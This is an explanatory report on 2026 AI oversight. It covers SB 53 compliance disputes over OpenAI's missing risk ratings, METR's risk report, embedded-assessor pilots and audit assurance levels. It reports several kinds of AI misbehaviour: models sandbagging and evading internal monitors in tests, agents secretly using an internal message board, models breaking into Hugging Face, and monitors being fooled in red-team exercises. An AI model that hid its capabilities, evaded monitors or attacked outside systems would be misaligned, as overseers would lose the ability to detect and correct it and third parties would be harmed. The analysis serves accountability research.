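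A company can also weaken its framework. It only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

In May 2026 OpenAI published OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designated as its framework under California law. It also kept its older policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The two differ in several ways:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
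|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Compliance with the law in California and the EU |
| Risk categories | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3, but none defined for manipulation |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
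| Response at the top level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | "Appropriate" safeguards, and no release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |

For hacking and biological weapons, Tier 2 closely matches High, and Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word.

Loss of control has no equivalent in the older framework. OpenAI divided the subject among several "research categories", such as long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, and set no thresholds for them. The newer framework has three tiers:

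- Tier 1: the model can complete complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow tests that heavily prompt it to.
- Tier 2: the model is about as capable as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its written reasoning.
- Tier 3: the model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

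OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

### The missing ratings

On September 14, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the Midas Project's allegation about the GPT-5.6 preview released in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI published no tier for any of the three releases in any of the four categories, leaving twelve ratings missing. It could not have given the three manipulation ratings because it had not defined any tiers for that category.

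Set against the text of the law and the framework, the argument goes like this:

1. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its framework and to publish the results of assessments made under it.
2. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It also wrote that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches.
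3. OpenAI launched three models and published no tiers.
4. Therefore, it either skipped part of its assessment or withheld the result, and either would be a violation.

The second step is the most open to dispute. OpenAI promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and the "details" it promised to publish don't necessarily include a tier. OpenAI might argue that nobody can yet rate loss of control properly. The Institute for Security and Technology gave that argument some support in June, when it wrote that the loss-of-control metrics needed to implement OpenAI's proposals for a federal law did not yet exist. But OpenAI had written that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it found a rating impracticable, it could have explained why in the system cards.

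OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with specific legal requirements. This is a fair answer on hacking, because OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, and anyone who compares the definitions can work out that Astra belongs in Tier 3. It doesn't answer the complaint about loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category.

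OpenAI did publish evidence about this risk. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when testers pushed it to, and that it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, however, it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Tier 2 requires a model to evade detection "reliably", so Astra may be close to the boundary. By leaving out the rating, OpenAI avoided taking a position on whether Astra met the Tier 2 requirement.

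### Earlier allegations

In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the company's first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. At that level, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, and the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put them in place. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

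In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI mentions long-range autonomy where it describes the risk but not where it lists the safeguards. Its reading plausibly explains what the safeguards were for, but it adds a condition that the list doesn't contain. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the documents were unambiguous. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgment. The company had therefore written the rule, interpreted it, chosen the tests and judged the result.

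A dispute with Google the same month was also about wording. Drawing on the Midas Project's work, Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Google's Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". Google first replied that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said it had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this new model.

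### What a regulator would need to see

Anyone can check whether the ratings are missing by searching three system cards, which might take an hour. Under SB 53, their absence gives the attorney general a reason to investigate, and possibly to sue, over what would otherwise be only an inconsistency on OpenAI's part.

To decide whether OpenAI broke the law, the attorney general would need some of its internal records:

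- the full risk report for each of the three models;
- OpenAI's written justification for accepting the remaining risk, which the framework requires;
- dated records of whether staff assigned tiers before each release, and who reviewed them;
- if they assigned none, any reason they recorded at the time.

A regulator could use these records to confirm that OpenAI made an assessment, but not to judge whether the assessment was good. A company could test a model for one afternoon, publish "Tier 1" and appear to have complied. To judge the assessment, a regulator would need the test transcripts, staff who can interpret them, and probably access to the model to repeat some of the tests. SB 53 doesn't routinely give the state any of these.

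By early December, California had announced no penalty under SB 53 over the missing ratings. In February, the attorney general's office had declined to confirm or deny any investigation of GPT-5.3-Codex. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the office said it had demanded information about incidents involving OpenAI's models and was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law.

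State officials had concluded that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger SB 53, according to Mission Local. The attorney general sued OpenAI in November over that break-in and similar incidents, and the title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead. In the complaint, the attorney general accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, even a regulator with subpoena power may wait a long time for the records it needs to judge the missing ratings.

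### The incentive to promise less

SB 53 penalizes a company for failing to follow its own framework, so the company can reduce its legal risk by promising less in it. A framework with fewer commitments also leaves less to publish, because the company has to summarize only the assessments it made under that framework. Vague wording also helps if the attorney general alleges a false statement about compliance, because the company can more easily defend its own reading as reasonable.

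Gallagher thinks this is already happening. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that defined risk tiers but attached no binding safeguards to them. The company left its more detailed commitments in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

Similarly, only one of OpenAI's two documents, the Preparedness Framework, contains its promise to halt development at the Critical level. After the Hugging Face break-in, several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's models seemed to have reached that level. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached it and paused some internal work on the model until it could strengthen security, Fortune (2026) reported. A voluntary promise can therefore still influence a company, although OpenAI decided for itself when the pause could end.

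SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document contains the promise, including a voluntary policy. OpenAI may be free to depart from its Preparedness Framework, but it can't claim to have followed the framework when it knows it didn't.

The fines are too small to change the incentive much. The maximum would be $3 million if each of the three releases counted as one violation, or $12 million if each of the twelve missing ratings did. Even $12 million is less than 0.002% of OpenAI's value, which Gallagher puts at $730 billion. Bad publicity and a lawsuit that exposes internal documents would probably harm the company more. But it can avoid those, as well as the fines, by revising its framework before a release.

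One defense of SB 53 is that legislators would write worse rules than the companies do. Gallagher cites Dean Ball's argument that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so the law's flexibility may be a strength. Gallagher agrees that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but proposes a system like accounting's, in which an independent board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board.

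Stricter promises could also distort the tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But if a company runs its own tests, a regulator that bans vague promises may only push the company to understate what its systems can do.

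Common minimum standards would at least stop companies from gaining an advantage by promising less than their competitors. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and the company's head of global affairs called for mandatory national standards. The request may be sincere, but OpenAI can afford expensive safeguards more easily than a smaller competitor can. A simpler improvement would let companies keep defining their own tiers but require them to publish a rating in every category for every release, or give a specific reason for leaving one out.

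New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar to SB 53 but allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU's code of practice gives companies less choice over what they promise. Every company that signs its safety chapter must assess the same four risks that OpenAI uses as its categories, including loss of control. Signatories also send their full frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, so it can examine assessments that the public never sees. OpenAI describes its published framework as only a summary of the one it maintains under the code. Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

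## Outside assessors inside AI companies: METR's risk report and OpenAI's pilot

Most of the records that would show whether an AI company follows its own rules stay inside the company. Outside assessors, the people or organizations that examine a company's models or practices and report on them, can see some of these records if the company agrees. In 2026 several companies agreed, on terms that limited what the assessors could learn and publish.

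METR, the nonprofit that later investigated the Hugging Face break-in, published one of the most ambitious of these assessments in May. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16.

### What METR examined at four companies

METR assessed each company, including how it used and monitored its agents, whereas outside assessments had usually covered one model at the time of its release. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies decided which of their non-public information it could disclose.

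METR investigated whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

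The reassuring part of this conclusion holds only if the company opens an investigation and gives the shutdown priority. Less than four months after METR's assessment window closed, OpenAI staff found agents using an internal system as a message board and let the test continue. OpenAI had started the test itself, so the agents were not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense. Still, METR's conclusion is little reassurance when a company sees the signs and continues anyway.

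Some of METR's best evidence came from a researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. The researcher acted as a hostile model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models do their hardest thinking in writing, where a monitor can read it, so METR judged that the same attack would be very hard for a model.

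That judgment assumes that a model's written reasoning accurately reflects what it is doing. METR ran experiments on this, but also relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. Even a finding about how well a monitor works therefore depended partly on what the companies said about their training.

### How the terms weakened the evidence

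METR wrote that its pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and it listed the reasons itself.

Until a company had approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot without METR disclosing it. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left, and they can't treat the four companies that stayed as a fair sample of the industry. A company with an unusually bad result would have had the strongest reason to leave. The four stayed even though METR's conclusion was uncomfortable, so the right to leave may have done little damage this time. It still gave each company some leverage when it argued with METR about what to remove.

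Companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the missing material was not important to its conclusions. But it flagged a redaction only if it considered the material highly relevant, which it called a subjective judgment, and some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. Readers can't check reasoning that depends on evidence they can't see, so they have to rely on METR's competence and honesty. Both seem high, but a reader might have weighed the missing details differently.

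METR admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgment. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. Cutting such claims can be reasonable, but if METR was stricter with weak criticism than with weak praise, its omissions consistently made the companies look slightly better. They probably didn't change the main conclusion, since they were marginal.

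METR's decision not to invite comparisons between companies may matter more. A regulator or a large customer would want to know which of the four has the weakest monitoring. That company also has less reason to improve if nobody outside can identify it.

The companies could not veto the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments. METR called this arrangement a meaningful improvement over earlier ones. But five weeks later, METR (2026) published an evaluation of a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text.

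### Apollo Research's argument for working inside the company

METR published that evaluation on June 26, the day before OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the agents' message board. About two weeks later, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face.

Apollo Research, a group that tests models for scheming, thinks this kind of testing could not have caught the problem. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such incidents arise long before the final version of a model, which is what outsiders usually get to test. It adds that many risks depend on the model and, just as much, on the procedures around it, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to worrying behavior. A model may also behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo proposes embedded assessors,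 outsiders who work inside the company with the same access as its employees.

*Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, similarly argues that outside evaluators such as Apollo and METR lack the time and access they need to test models rigorously.

Apollo's claim about the break-in is nearly right. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, so testing a model about to go on sale would have missed it. METR had a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently without the usual safeguards. Tests on that version might have shown that it would attack outside systems, but they could not have shown that OpenAI was running its hacking tests without its usual monitors.

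However, access alone would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI's on-call staff already had full access and still let the test continue. An embedded assessor would have needed to understand why the message board mattered and to reach someone with the authority to stop the test. The assessor's advantage would have been that they had no stake in finishing the test on schedule.

Apollo Research also argues that embedding assessors helps when developers can't publish their training records. Outsiders have little reason to believe a developer's claims about records they can't see, but an embedded assessor can read the records and report only the conclusion. Apollo adds that assessors can build expertise by doing this at several developers, but concedes that the approach works only if such reviews become normal practice. However, an assessor whose work depends on access to every large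 developer has good reason not to offend any of them.

### Two pledges and OpenAI's terms

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to give embedded outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". In a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he said they should verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He committed Anthropic to this immediately, whatever other companies did. On September 12 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

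Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles ask assessors to examine the company's safety cases, including whether the evidence is sound and whether staff followed the conditions. OpenAI was thus inviting scrutiny of its own conduct, whereas Google DeepMind's reviewers had been unable to examine how that company behaved. Under the principles, a company gets time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them and may request redactions.

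Giving a company time to fix a security flaw before the report comes out is reasonable, since publishing earlier could help attackers. The delay is also useful if the assessor finds that nobody reads alerts on Sundays, provided the report still includes what the assessor found before the fix.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and the assessors have published others.

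| Assessor | What it is to examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with a test of its monitors planned | METR sets its own priorities within that one run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
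| Goodfire, which studies the internals of models | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |

Amodei pledged ongoing access, but OpenAI's assessors stay only for a limited time. Suppose a company's monitoring breaks down for two weeks at a random point in the year and leaves no record. A six-week visit would overlap with the breakdown about (6 + 2)/52 = 15% of the time, and a four-month visit about 37% of the time. Assessors who can read good logs from before they arrived would do much better, so which records they can read matters as much as how long they stay.

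Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access Transluce will have. It gets a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, together with selected internal tests, transcripts of earlier runs and safety case documents. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce says this is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

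The biggest gap is the assessors' limited access to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

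Documents written for an assessor rarely show who ignored a warning. By questioning people, Haddon-Cave learned how they had handled the Nimrod safety case. Messages between OpenAI's staff would probably be the best evidence of what they knew about the message board in June. OpenAI told NPR that this kind of assessment had no standards yet, that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees.

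Employees on an approved list at least know that they are allowed to talk, which matters because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. But the list also lets OpenAI choose whom the assessors interview, and an employee with bad news may not want the company to know about the conversation.

Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. An attestation is worth more than an employee's informal remark because the company has underwritten it, but a company will be least willing to underwrite facts that embarrass it. OpenAI can also ask for confidential evidence to be redacted, though not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

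Transluce has editorial control over its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because such a model was behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found signs of similar behavior in an internal model this winter, its public report could not mention them.

Transluce takes disagreements first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly, but nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation can settle a dispute. The committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This may be the most useful of these terms, because the committee's part-time members otherwise depend heavily on what the company's staff tell them.

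**Conflicts of interest.** OpenAI's protocols cover disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods", which usually means a wait before someone can move between an assessor and the company it assessed. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR accepts none for its risk assessments, although companies supply access and computing. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member who takes part. It says it may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but a company could also use this power to keep out a difficult assessor.

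Goodfire is the hardest of the four to regard as an outside assessor. Mowshowitz thinks its work closely resembles contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests some independence, but the possibility of another offer would give it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. That incentive would matter much more if OpenAI cited Goodfire's work to reassure the public than if Goodfire were mostly helping OpenAI's engineers find problems.

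Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. The published terms support both points. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord on working with outside evaluators, and did not mention the pledge.

### Apollo's complaint in December

Apollo accepted the pilot even though it thought the terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI now interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training".

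Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. He said he was disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence the decision while talks were still going on. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety. All three statements appear in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), which reported on December 5 that the talks were continuing.

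Chen's word "initial" leaves room for both men to be right about the access on offer in early December. OpenAI's announcement is a better test of whether the access had shrunk. It gave Apollo four claims to assess:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's control.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behavior.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

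For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected released and unreleased models, test results, monitoring systems and the behavior those systems had flagged. Meinke described an offer limited to one part of one model's training, which would include little of this. If that description is accurate, OpenAI offered less than it had announced, although it could partly dispute this because it promised only "selected" models. Nightingale reached the same conclusion in a memo and judged the access insufficient for assessing the claims.

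The scope of the records assessors can read strongly affects what they can find. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that models had made ten attempts at subversion during internal use, each in a different record. Assessors who read a random half of the records would have about a 0.1% chance of missing all ten (0.5¹⁰). If they read a random twentieth, the chance would be about 60% (0.95¹⁰). If OpenAI gave them only training records, they would miss all ten however carefully they read, because the attempts happened during internal use.

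A report that found no subversion would therefore mean very little unless readers knew what Apollo had been able to see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its working conditions publicly as an essential part of the agreement, and the dispute supports this. Chen's reply also suggests that an assessor may lose some goodwill by using that right. Apollo could withdraw, but then it would have nothing to report, and OpenAI would still have three other assessors.

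OpenAI has its own reason to settle, because its position on oversight would be harder to defend if outside assessors said they couldn't do the job. Faisal reports that the company has resisted publicly led oversight on the grounds that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, and has offered outside assessors as the alternative.

### What Anthropic has delivered

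Anthropic acted on its pledge sooner and with fewer restrictions. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on September 18 that Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of assessment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported on October 15 that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access.

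Anthropic gave the six-member team equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Japanese journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported that the team could use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions but can require it to redact certain sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

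METR published a first result on November 5, an assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. METR interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal figures on computing, headcount and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

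Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public received an uncertain estimate without much of its support. METR could say how much was missing, but the public has to trust its reading of the redacted evidence.

Even before October, the public had learned something through METR's access to confidential documents that it could not have learned from Anthropic's own reports. In the private version of its August report, Anthropic thought it plausible that AI had more than doubled the pace of its research, but its public estimate was less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference mattered because of the threshold in Anthropic's policy.

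The November assessment is only a partial test of the pledge. METR's staff worked from August 12 to October 29, so most of their time at Anthropic came before the company announced employee-like access. They also studied the pace of research, which is relevant to one of Anthropic's thresholds. But it is little evidence of whether the company keeps its other safety commitments or reports its incidents, the first two jobs in Amodei's pledge.

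Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in September that METR could never be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it was too small and too close to the company, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the independence rules for accountants.

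METR has since contradicted Anthropic's public wording and reported its heavy redactions, which is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. Accenture has far more staff than METR, but it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits commercially when customers think AI is safe.

The objection about authority is harder to answer. METR has less authority than the bank supervisors Amodei compared embedded assessors to. Regulators sometimes place these supervisors inside banks, which can't remove them, and the supervisor's agency can order a bank to change its practices. METR can only publish its findings, subject to redactions, for as long as Anthropic lets it stay.

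## Auditing the whole company: assurance levels and the White House accord

The outside assessments of 2026 mostly covered one part of a company at a time, such as a single training run at OpenAI or the pace of research at Anthropic. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed that auditors examine the whole company, much as accountants check all of a company's finances rather than one account. Eight months later, six companies promised the White House to hire outside auditors but did not specify how much those auditors would see.

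Brundage and colleagues want to prevent what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part of a company and draws a conclusion about all of it. For example, a company may secure its public service well but not the computers that store its models' weights. A thief who takes the weights can run the model without the filters the auditor tested. An auditor therefore has to examine a company's models and software, its computing hardware, and its governance, including who makes decisions and how staff respond to incidents.

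Some contributors to the proposal work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably carry out some of these audits. They have a stake in the idea, but they also know from experience what companies are reluctant to show.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An auditor would state the level of each audit so that readers know how strong a conclusion it can support.

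| Level | Duration | Access to systems | Access to records and staff | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with filters on or off | Organization chart, written statements by the company, interviews with a few key staff | Tests found no sign that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
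| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the model's internals; samples of training and testing logs | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, computing allocations; interviews across departments | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and staff followed the release procedure for this model |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and detailed logs, with continuous monitoring | Any process, decision or relevant employee; internal messages about safety | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
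| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs everywhere; checks on the chips themselves | Full access for several independent teams; inspections at short notice | The company kept to an agreed restriction, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mostly on direct evidence and can catch negligence or cherry-picked test results, but still assumes that nobody is actively lying. An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment. AAL-4 is for cases where the audit must catch even a determined cheat, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

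Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January they thought AAL-1 was already possible and AAL-2 would be possible by midyear. If significant investment began soon, they thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

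METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic resembles AAL-2 in length and access, but it covered only one question, so it was not an audit of the whole company.

A conclusion at any assurance level can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse automatically if one of them changes. Areas that change slowly, such as governance, might need a thorough review only once or twice a year.

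### Checking a promise about computing power

The levels are easier to compare when applied to a single claim, such as "the safety team received the computing power it was promised". OpenAI made such a promise in 2023, and the public learned the outcome only from unnamed insiders. Suppose a company promises its safety team 20% of its computing power, then reports that the team used 20 million of the company's 100 million processor-hours last quarter.

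An AAL-1 auditor could get that statement in writing and ask the head of the safety team whether it is true. That one interview may be enough to expose the problem if the answer is no, but if the answer is yes, the auditor can report only that two people at the company agree the statement is true.

At AAL-2, the auditor could read the allocation records, interview researchers about requests that managers refused, and check some of the jobs recorded as safety work. If 10% of those jobs were really product development, a random sample of 50 would have about a 99.5% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9⁵⁰), though the auditor would still have to recognize it.

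The total is harder to check. Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take claims about computing on trust, because tracking all of a company's computing is technically difficult. If the company in the example had used another 60 million processor-hours on machines missing from the records, the safety team's real share would be 20/160, or 12.5%, even though every record of the team's own work was accurate.

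An AAL-3 auditor would have detailed accounts of the company's computing and could read managers' messages about the team's requests. That should be enough to confirm the 20% unless the company had gone to great lengths to deceive the auditor. In that case, only AAL-4, with its inspections and checks on the chips, is meant to find the missing 60 million hours.

A promise of a fixed number of processor-hours would be much easier to check than a percentage, because the auditor would need to verify only what the team received. AAL-2 might be enough for that. Better records would not settle whether the team spent the hours on worthwhile safety research, because that is a scientific judgment.

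### What six companies promised the White House

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls worked, and a board committee at each company to evaluate the auditors' reports. They were already taking or had promised some of these steps.

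The accord had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a meeting on December 3 with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
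| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has named an auditor and published a roadmap, but they will have more trouble finding out whether the internal team can stop anything.

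Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found no enforcement mechanism. The accord also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet its commitment by signing a contract on December 31, even if it gave the auditor nothing to review until the following summer.

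The companies also did not agree on a standard for the audits, and the auditor's task is unclear. Rugaber and colleagues describe it as assessing the companies' controls. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes it as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended. In December the White House wrote that the internal team and the auditor would "monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An audit of controls would have to cover how the company behaves, but a company could plausibly "monitor model safety" by paying for a few weeks of tests on one model, which would be AAL-1 at best.

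The order of the deadlines also limits what the first reviews can achieve. Each company hires its auditor a month before its minimum standards, which it writes itself, are due. The board committee is supposed to meet within 31 days of the deadline for hiring the auditor. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so in January most committees will be able to confirm that their company has an auditor but will probably not learn much from that auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic could be further ahead if they count the assessors they already have.

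### Voluntary audits or a law

The best argument for the voluntary approach is speed. The companies set their first deadlines just over two months after signing the accord, while Congress had failed all year to agree on a bill. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start" and said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

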